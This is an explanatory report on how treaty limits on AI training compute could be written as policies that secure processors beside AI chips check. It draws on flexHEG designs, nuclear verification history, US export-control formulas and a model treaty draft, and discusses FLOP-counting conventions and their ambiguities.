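# Encoding treaty limits as machine-checkable policies for AI chips

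## What would it mean for an AI chip to enforce a treaty limit?

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The largest training runs use many thousands of them at once. Several researchers have proposed that, if states agree to limit AI development, each chip should carry a small secure processor, called a governor here, that checks the chip's work against the limits. In some versions the governor also stops work that exceeds them. The governor's policy is the set of rules it evaluates, including their numerical values. No such treaty exists, and nobody has put such a chip into service. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design, flexHEG. It calls the governor a guarantee processor and the policy a ruleset.

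### Why the limits count computation

Training a model takes an enormous number of basic arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and that number is a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why regulators use this measure. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Very few firms make the advanced chips, so governments can deny access to them. Finally, operations can be counted, so a law can specify a number of them.

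Some laws already use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it adds duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. An American executive order of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both schemes relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them.

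The gap matters because a developer can misdescribe its work. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that reports using 80% of its data centre to run finished models and 20% for training, while the whole data centre works on one large training run. Within one country, a cloud provider might notice, but rival states may have no intermediary that both would trust with such detailed access to their AI programmes. An inspector who could see enough to check the report would also see how the models work, so flexHEG uses a machine to do the checking instead.

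### What sits beside the chip

For robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne recommend placing the governor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the AI chip, so that it can watch the traffic and cut it off. They call this arrangement an interlock. It lets engineers treat the AI chip as a black box, without having to trust the manufacturer's internal design. The interlock could be a block on the chip's own silicon, a small separate die next to it, or a replacement for the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Replacing the network card is a promising option for chips now in use, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary.

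A sealed enclosure surrounds the chip and the governor. When sensors in its walls detect tampering, they trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside. One such sensor is a fine conductive mesh whose resistance changes when cut. A harsher setting also destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The rest is fairly ordinary computer security. Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device's hardware, and here it includes the code that evaluates the policy. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Attestation is a device's signed record of its own identity and configuration, which others can check remotely. A device with secure boot runs only firmware with the right signature, so whoever holds the signing keys controls the policy. In an international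 flexHEG scheme, several states would have to sign the firmware jointly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might need a new update about every three months, and that the governor would block the chip if it didn't receive one.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose the policy caps any training run at 10^26 FLOP, a figure Petrie and Aarne use for illustration, and a developer wants to train a model on ten thousand chips.

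The developer's software first declares which chips will exchange data. Each governor reads the declaration, looks up the public keys of the receiving governors and sends them a new encryption key. Chips outside the declared group then cannot read the traffic, and the governors have a reliable map of the cluster. Encryption uses computing power, and the amount depends on where the governor is located. For an Nvidia H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power to encrypt traffic to the wider network, 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and 11% for all traffic with the chip's memory. Their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions and 5% if regulations demanded it.

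During the run, each governor counts the operations its own chip performs. It can use the contents of the chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power draw. The performance counters give the figure directly, but they are part of the AI chip, which the other side may have no reason to trust. An owner would find it hard to fake power draw without altering the hardware, but power draw measures computation only indirectly. If the governor uses several sources together, a cheat has to keep all of them consistent. The governor can also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. Checking one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip this way would take about half a percent of that chip's computing power.

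Because no single governor monitors the whole run, data leaving a chip carries a log of the operations that produced it, and the receiving governor merges that log into its own. The governor then compares the number of operations in the merged log with the limit of 10^26. It lets data keep flowing while the count is below the limit and halts the work when the count reaches it.

The governors can also sign a statement that the run took fewer than L operations, based on the combined records of individual chips (A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations). A rival government can then confirm that the total is below L without learning the exact figure or anything about the model's design. A data-centre owner can prove that no run in the building exceeds the limit by accounting for every workload until the sum matches the building's full capacity.

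Limits that a chip can check by counting are the easiest to enforce. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for software vulnerabilities is the same computation whether the user means to fix the flaws or exploit them, and nothing on the chip shows which the user intends. Many safety properties of advanced models also lack a definition precise enough to check automatically.

### Verification or enforcement

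The imagined run could end with a halt or a signed statement, and an agreement could rely on either. In what *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls a verification-based agreement, the governor blocks nothing. States use the signed statements to show each other that they are complying. If one state violates the agreement, the others retaliate through other channels, and probably also stop complying themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the policy themselves.

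The main argument for enforcement is that it makes the agreement harder to abandon quickly. A state that cannot rewrite the policy alone would have to manufacture new chips without governors, which takes time and gives the other states a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie think this could matter most to a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, since it might otherwise feel pressed to use its military advantage while it still has one. Enforcement also binds people who do not fear retaliation, such as terrorists. It could also reduce the need to track who owns which chip, although Aarne and Petrie expect some inspections anyway, because they do not trust the enclosures to withstand unsupervised attack.

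Dalrymple's original vision for flexHEG was a chip that enforced a multilateral policy entirely on its own, with no reports to any authority and no register of owners. Dalrymple and three co-authors concluded in the overview that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Such a chip would need rules it could check without outside information, and a degree of confidence in the hardware that nobody could justify before years of use. States might also regard a binding policy inside their own machines as a breach of sovereignty. A governor that only verifies gives states no new coercive power.

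Aarne and Petrie also argue that verification alone may be more stable than enforcement. If one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its chips from the policy, then under verification the other state can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects the breach. Under enforcement, the other state's chips stay locked, and if any update needs the cheating state's signature, that state can keep them locked by withholding it.

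They support this with a small model of two blocs, in which both stay in the agreement if three conditions hold: each values winning an AI race at about one and a half times the existing balance of power, the first to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning, and each sees at least a 10% chance that an uncoordinated race ends in catastrophe. A simplified version shows how much the result depends on the first defector's chance of winning. Let the existing balance be worth 1, winning *w*, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If *p* is the first defector's chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe, defection is worth (1 − *c*) × *p* × *w*. With *w* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.75, defecting is better than staying in only when *c* is below about 11%. A flaw that frees one side's chips might raise *p* to 0.85, and the perceived chance of catastrophe would then have to reach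 about 22% before staying in was the better choice.

These inputs are governments' beliefs, which nobody has measured, so the model supports the direction of the argument better than any particular threshold. Aarne and Petrie would instead favor enforcement as the safer choice if breaking the rules for a few hours could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage, because detection would come too late. They did not find that plausible in April 2025, but this is their premise most vulnerable to progress in AI.

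A policy might mix approaches, blocking a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright and relying on verified test results for the rest. A chip owner could also voluntarily accept a rule for a fixed period, during which the owner could not lift it and others could confirm that it was in force.

### What exists in December 2026

Ansari's survey, from April 2026, sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four grades of readiness. The ones that matter most here come out as follows.

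| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip, secure enough for governance | Requires R&D |
| Verifiable claims from a flexHEG governor | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

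The ratings come from published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings would not reflect secret government hardware.

Chips already on sale have much of the hardware that enforcement could build on. The Nvidia H100 has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot, attestation and counters that track FLOP. But Nvidia designed the security features for cloud customers who share machines, and they do not protect the chip against an owner who can physically tamper with it. The counters are debugging tools that firmware can access. Ansari also reports that attestation on these chips did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, whereas frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

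The enclosure is further from being ready. Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices with the highest certification for tamper response under the American FIPS 140 standard, all made to protect cryptographic keys. None has to shed the 1,200 watts of heat that a current AI chip can produce, and Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. Ansari proposes a lower standard. Because opening and editing chips one at a time in a laboratory does not scale to thousands, it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find, which is roughly how international nuclear inspection works. Ansari is more worried about a backdoor added at the factory, which would be present in every chip of a production run.

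Time is the harder constraint. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. An older estimate, cited by Ansari, is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. By these estimates, a manufacturer that began now would finish between 2030 and the end of 2034. The flexHEG designers had hoped for deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the present wave of data-centre building, but that is no longer possible for anything built into the silicon. Replacement network cards or modified firmware could be ready sooner but would provide weaker protection.

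### Where governments stand

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that a governor on an AI chip could enforce. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow frontier development, on the grounds that America had to stay ahead of China. That same weekend, President Xi promoted a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable.

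Two weeks later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover. China has called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

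In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The arrangement does not commit either country to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). As it stands, the pledge contains nothing that a chip could measure.

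Some lawyers are more hopeful about limits on development itself. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on building and releasing frontier models can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. The hardware can be developed without a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect the key components to be developed first because companies want to prevent theft of their models and because of American export controls. They expect international use to follow only if governments later decide they need it.

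## Have negotiated limits been turned into formulas and machine tests before?

Governments have reduced several earlier limits to a formula or a machine's yes-or-no answer. Nuclear inspectors faced the problem most like the one a governor is meant to solve, because they needed one state to prove something about a secret object without letting the other state examine it.

### Red and green lights for plutonium

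In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for inspecting plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. The exact mass and isotopic make-up of such plutonium can be secret, and an ordinary inspection instrument would reveal both. Experts therefore agreed on a few attributes, which are properties that an item either has or lacks.

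*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three attributes to check: the item contains plutonium, its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (which marks it as weapons-grade), and its plutonium mass exceeds an agreed threshold. Negotiators had not yet set the mass threshold, and Langner and colleagues expected it to vary with the stockpile under inspection. The engineers could still specify the device and leave that number blank, much as a chip's policy could keep its thresholds in a separate parameter file.

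Choosing the threshold required care, because a number close to the true mass of a weapon component would reveal that secret. One American prototype used 500 grams. The United States had already disclosed that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much.

The Russian nuclear laboratory at Sarov later built a working device, the AVNG, with a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, describes how it works. A gamma-ray detector checks for the energies characteristic of plutonium and compares the radiation from two plutonium isotopes in a narrow band near 640 keV. A neutron counter's reading, combined with the isotope ratio, gives the mass. A computer inside a shielded enclosure compares each result with its threshold. The enclosure's only output is a set of lights, green if the item has the attribute and red if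 it doesn't.

An item with 3.5 kg of weapons-grade plutonium and one with 2.1 kg produce the same three green lights, so a host could remove more than a kilogram from the heavier item without changing the display. Inspectors would need seals or other monitoring to detect the removal. A governor that certifies only that a training run stayed below a limit has the same weakness, but like the lights, it keeps the exact figure confidential.

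The device also has an open mode, which gives inspectors some reason to trust the lights by showing the full readings for unclassified test material. It enters this mode only when it detects a container with special grooves cut into its sides. Langner and colleagues kept the security circuits separate from the measuring equipment, which gets no signal about which mode is in use and so should behave the same way in both. They also report that two early American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode. Engineers had no diagnostic information in that mode and spent much time tracking the faults down.

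American observers attended a demonstration of the AVNG in June 2009, after the initiative had lapsed. They watched the measurements on video from a separate room. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, which then had to appear in it. The laboratory had made four plutonium sources for the demonstration. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct lights.

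| Test source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |
| 2 kg, ratio 0.10 | Green | On the threshold | On the threshold |

The fourth source would have been the hardest test, because the ranges of its certified values, 2,000 ± 5 grams and 0.10 ± 0.01, include the limits. Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring it, and neither account of the device gives an error margin at the thresholds. The demonstration is good evidence that the method works on clear cases, but a state that wants as much as a limit allows will produce borderline ones.

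### The 150-kiloton limit

Borderline cases caused a decade of trouble under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Kissinger learned that the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150, and he raised the offer. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The 150-kiloton limit did not apply until 1976, so both sides could first run large tests for their next generation of warheads.

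Neither side could watch the other's explosions, so each relied on seismology. An analyst measured the height of the first seismic waves at many stations, corrected for distance and averaged the results into a magnitude. A second formula linked magnitude to yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The United States kept its values of A and B secret. It had derived them mostly from its own tests in Nevada, along with some French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits more of it. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and the bias correction has to remove the difference. The Americans had seen how large the effect could be in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

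The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, puts the offset between the two sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. As a simplified example, suppose magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold rise in yield, and the true offset is 0.35. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 336 kilotons with no correction, and about 224 with half the proper correction.

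As soon as the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction. To avoid underestimating any Soviet test, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, and the United States used roughly that. Van der Vink and Paine blame that choice for the accusations of "likely" Soviet violations that Washington repeated from 1981 until 1990.

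*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 Heritage Foundation advocacy paper, gave the accusers' opposing account. It complained that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation, and that tests that had appeared to yield 300 kilotons became compliant on paper. This understandably persuaded people, because the constant changed after tests had appeared to exceed the limit, and outsiders could not inspect the formula.

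The geological evidence supports the correction, though. The Office of Technology Assessment cites measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and several kinds of seismic wave that point to unusually hot rock under Nevada. Van der Vink directed that study, so it and the 1993 article should count as one source. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also concluded that neglecting the geological differences had led to false charges of cheating. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For the four tests with suitable recordings from Norway, the seismic measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found a very good fit between a recalibrated formula and yields that Russia had announced. Both comparisons depend on Moscow having reported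 the yields truthfully.

Even a perfect bias correction would have left random error. American officials described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a true 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tests right at the 150-kiloton limit, about half its tests will look like violations. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same method to them.

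Random measurement error is an unreliable way to hide a violation, especially over several tests. Some officials nevertheless treated the error range as room to cheat, and the Defense Department told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. That is possible, but a state planning a 300-kiloton test would have had only about one chance in 40 of a reading of 150 or less, and an equal chance of one above 600. An unrecognised bias is more dangerous because it shifts every reading in the same direction.

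Analysts can reduce random error by combining independent measurements. If each of *n* methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* raised to the power 1/√*n*, so a factor of 2 falls to about 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. Averaging does not remove bias, so the two sides also had to calibrate the formula against explosions of known yield at each site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only on ratification. The Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and this delayed the exchange of data that would have improved the measurements. The exchange took place in 1988.

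The treaty contained one tolerance, nicknamed the "whoops" clause, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year did not count as violations. It covered bombs that exploded with more force than their designers had predicted. It did not specify how far a foreign seismologist's estimate had to exceed 150 kilotons before anyone could call the test a violation.

Reagan responded by renegotiating verification around an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians bury an electrical cable about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable is crushed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the resulting protocol provides for both seismic monitoring and this kind of measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. The main change was that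 each side gained access to the other's test site and no longer had to depend on readings from abroad.

The new method, CORRTEX, also had adjustable constants. Its advertised accuracy was a factor of 1.3, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought a well-calibrated seismic network could match. Near the limit, an error of one metre in the distance from bomb to cable shifts the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine report that in one American test with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, a broad slice of the data gave an average of 110 and a narrower slice gave 60, and that analysts knew which slice to use only from experience with that rock. During a joint experiment in Nevada in 1988, CORRTEX measurements put an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while Soviet seismologists put it at 140. The State Department declared the test compliant.

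### Formulas for chips

Export controls apply the same approach to the hardware that a governor would sit beside, although a single government writes these rules and can change them alone. The United States has changed both its thresholds and its formula. In the 1990s it rated computers by composite theoretical performance, which combined a machine's speeds at different kinds of arithmetic and adjusted them for the length of the numbers. In 2006 it switched to adjusted peak performance, which counts only floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. This suited scientific supercomputers, but most operations on AI chips use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the formula does not count.

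The present measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it operates on. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed, so TPP stays about the same whichever precision the maker advertises. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links. The October 2023 revision dropped the condition about links and added a test of performance per unit of chip area, so that buyers could not avoid the rule by assembling many small chips.

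In January 2026 the US Commerce Department added two more numerical thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Previously, the US presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China. Under the new rule, officials consider an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

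Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 4,800 gigabytes a second. The chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, about three-quarters of the limit. Its bandwidth is also low enough, so the H200 passes. AMD's MI325X, at 1,300 trillion operations a second, has a TPP of 20,800, close enough to the limit that a version 1% faster would fail.

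The narrow gap is probably deliberate. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that both chips could go to China, as JD Supra recounts, and the rule setting the thresholds followed in January. Like the 150-kiloton limit, these thresholds seem to have been set to match what a government had already decided to permit.

The rule closes some gaps that a manufacturer might exploit. Any traffic between the chip and its memory that does not count as interconnect bandwidth must count as memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot reroute data into an unmeasured category. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it was published, and applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must check each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The rule gives no error margin for these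 checks, which hardly matters for the H200 but could matter a good deal for the MI325X.

To get a licence, the exporter needs more than a passing score. It must also show that total exports of the product to China, measured in TPP, are no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers. Testing a single chip can't establish that. Other conditions concern military use and the buyer's screening of remote customers, and officials have to judge those themselves.

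### Calibrating a count of FLOP

A cap on training compute would need the error margin that the test ban lacked. Suppose governors could count operations to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, and a treaty set the cap at 10^26 FLOP. A run that used exactly 10^26 FLOP could produce a reading from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. The parties would have to decide in advance whether a governor should halt a run at a reading of 10^26, which would stop some lawful runs early, or wait for a higher reading, which would let some runs exceed the cap.

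Bias would be the greater worry if American and Chinese developers trained on different chips. A counting method tuned on one country's hardware could give consistently wrong results for the other's, as the Nevada formula did for tests in Kazakhstan. The parties could guard against this by running workloads of known size on every approved type of chip. Experience with the test ban suggests doing so before the limit takes effect, when neither side has yet accused the other of anything. They would also need an agreed way to replace the formula, because new kinds of chip or training could weaken the link between compute and capability, just as a formula that counted only 64-bit arithmetic became a poor measure of AI chips.

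## How does a sentence in a treaty become a rule a chip can evaluate?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full example of a treaty that limits AI training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their treaty, which this report calls the model draft, would bind a coalition led by the United States and China.

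Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans post-training, the further training of an already trained model, above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs need no approval.

Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip checks to need another two to five years of development, so they wrote these rules for human inspectors. The rules still suit a governor better than most treaty language does, because they depend on numbers.

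### From an aim to a number

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No instrument measures whether an AI has that ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead.

The draft treats intent in a similar way. If a developer trains a model without authorisation and exceeds the limits, the parties assume that the developer was trying to create superintelligence. Nobody has to prove intent, so the governor only has to check a count against the limits.

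The rest of the translation is less tidy. Each term in the clause needs a measurable stand-in, someone to supply it, and a default for when it is missing. One possible version looks like this:

| Term in the draft | Stand-in | Who supplies it | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | A declared job that changes a model's parameters | Developer, with checks by governors | Treat the job as training |
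| FLOP | A weighted count of operations | Governors | Charge the chip's peak speed for the gap |
| Post-training | A run that starts from trained parameters | Developer | Treat the run as post-training |
| Estimated size | A total declared in advance | Developer | Use the count so far |
| Approval | Two digital signatures | American and Chinese inspectors | No approval |
| Permitted techniques | A fingerprint of the code that inspectors read | Inspectors | Refuse a run that needs approval |
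| Activity "deemed safe" | A signed exemption naming the run | The treaty's technical body | No exemption |

The defaults are deliberately strict, and the draft only partly supports them. Under the draft, the technical body may, but need not, refuse a run if the developer withholds data. A governor that automatically refused such runs would be stricter than the draft.

The first default could do real damage because most large AI services only run finished models, and the draft does not limit that. If a governor treated every undeclared job as training, a service using 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 34 minutes. A usable policy would need to let owners declare when they are only running finished models and let governors check samples of that work.

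### What counts as one operation

Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as FP8 (8 bits), FP16 (16 bits) and FP32 (32 bits). Operations in shorter formats usually run faster. The model draft counts the FP16-equivalent operations or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher, but it does not define "equivalent".

The simplest conversion scales each operation by the bit length of its numbers, so one FP32 operation counts as two FP16 operations and one FP8 operation counts as half. Because the higher of the raw and converted counts applies, FP8 operations still count in full, while FP32 operations count double. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations in FP32 would count as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit.

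By contrast, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have developers count every operation equally, whatever its format, when calculating the figures that the EU AI Act requires. The same run would stay at 6 × 10^23.

Another conversion could use the time an operation takes. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) reports that each of an H100's streaming multiprocessors, its many identical processing units, can do 4,096 FP16 operations per clock cycle on its matrix units, but 256 FP32 operations on its ordinary arithmetic units. An FP32 operation on the ordinary units would then count as sixteen FP16 operations on the matrix units.

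Even after the parties agree on a conversion, "whichever is higher" can be read in two ways. Suppose a run uses 6 × 10^23 operations in FP8 and 3 × 10^23 in FP32. If the governor adds first and then compares, both totals are 9 × 10^23 and the run is legal. If it picks the higher value for each operation and then adds, the total is 1.2 × 10^24 and the run is banned. A programmer could implement either reading in good faith, though the wording fits the first slightly better because it compares two totals.

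The parties also have to decide which arithmetic to count, because researchers have no single convention. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated AI research, leaves out the step that updates the model's parameters, along with simple operations on individual numbers. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) counts each addition, exponential or square root as one FLOP, and some more complicated functions as a fixed three to six FLOP. Either convention works for comparing methods within one study, but the parties to a treaty all need to count the same way.

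Recomputation makes a larger difference. During training, a chip can save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. According to NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, doing this for a whole layer of a model adds 30% to the layer's computation. A run that needs 8 × 10^23 FLOP without recomputation could execute about 1.04 × 10^24 with it. The European Commission lets developers leave the repeated work out of their count. The model draft refers to the number of operations "done", which seems to include the repeated work, although it doesn't make the AI model more capable.

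Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes in legal thresholds. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also calls for a standard method. The method has to be settled before a governor's code is written, because two governors with different conventions could reach different results for the same run even if neither had malfunctioned.

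### Peak speed or work done

A chip's advertised speed is its maximum. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the share of the maximum they achieve is called utilisation.

To explain its thresholds, the model draft estimates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. It assumes that each chip runs FP8 at 50% utilisation, or 989 trillion operations a second, which is also the chip's peak speed in FP16. At 50% utilisation in FP16, the same chips would take about 15 days, and the draft's estimate of two years to reach 10^24 FLOP would become four.

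Utilisation can be much lower than 50%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for the main phase of training on Nvidia B300 chips, excluding recomputation. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about five weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP.

Counting at peak speed would be easy to verify, because an inspector would just multiply the number of chips by their advertised speed and the hours they ran. But it would count idle time as work. At 21% utilisation, a run that performed 2.1 × 10^23 operations would be recorded as 10^24. The draft refers to operations "done", which favours counting actual work and using peak speed only when a reading is missing. Even then, each hour without readings would count as much as nearly five hours of measured work at 21% utilisation.

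The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating how much computation was actually done. One is based on hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed and the utilisation. The other is based on the model's design. For many large language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission expects developers' estimates to be accurate within 30%.

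Developers can accidentally get such formulas badly wrong. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, examined a training job on 288 chips whose software reported 54% utilisation, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The software's formula overcounted operations because it did not fit the model's design.

The counters measure how often the chip's matrix units are busy and how fast its clock is running. In controlled tests, after a correction for padding, they predicted utilisation to within two percentage points, which is a relative error of up to 10% when utilisation is 20%. Padding occurs because the chip multiplies matrices in fixed-size tiles and fills the unused space with zeros. It added 2–3% to the work on average, and 9% at most, for large matrices with convenient dimensions, but could add more than 50% for small ones.

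These counters give the same reading whatever format the chip is using, so the governor would also need a measure of how much of the work was in FP8, FP16 or FP32. They also don't count work done on the ordinary arithmetic units. A developer could hide training by moving it there, but it would run many times more slowly.

### Where a run begins and what belongs to it

The model draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. The definition covers reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and then learns from their scores. The draft does not make clear whether producing the attempts counts as part of the training run, since this step can take a great deal of computation but does not itself change the parameters.

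The European Commission is more specific about generated data. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The developer may exclude from the count safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A governor applying these rules would need information about what happened to each sample after it left the chip.

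In Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre attempts a more complete definition, which traces an AI's output back through all the computations whose results could have affected it. This would include the parent model's training, which closes a loophole. But it would also require records from every machine that contributed, including any used years earlier, so the definition is better suited to an auditor than to a chip.

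The post-training limit has a different problem. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that it is meant for models created before the treaty, because many of these are already public and nobody can recall them. Article IV, however, bans "any" post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^23 on post-training, for a total of half the main limit. The notes suggest that the post-training run is legal, but the article appears to ban it.

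Either way, the governor needs evidence of where the starting parameters came from. A developer could show that they are untrained by disclosing the random seed that produced them. The governor would then generate parameters from that seed and compare them with the starting parameters. To apply the narrower reading, it would also need reliable evidence of a trained model's age.

### Rounding and exact limits

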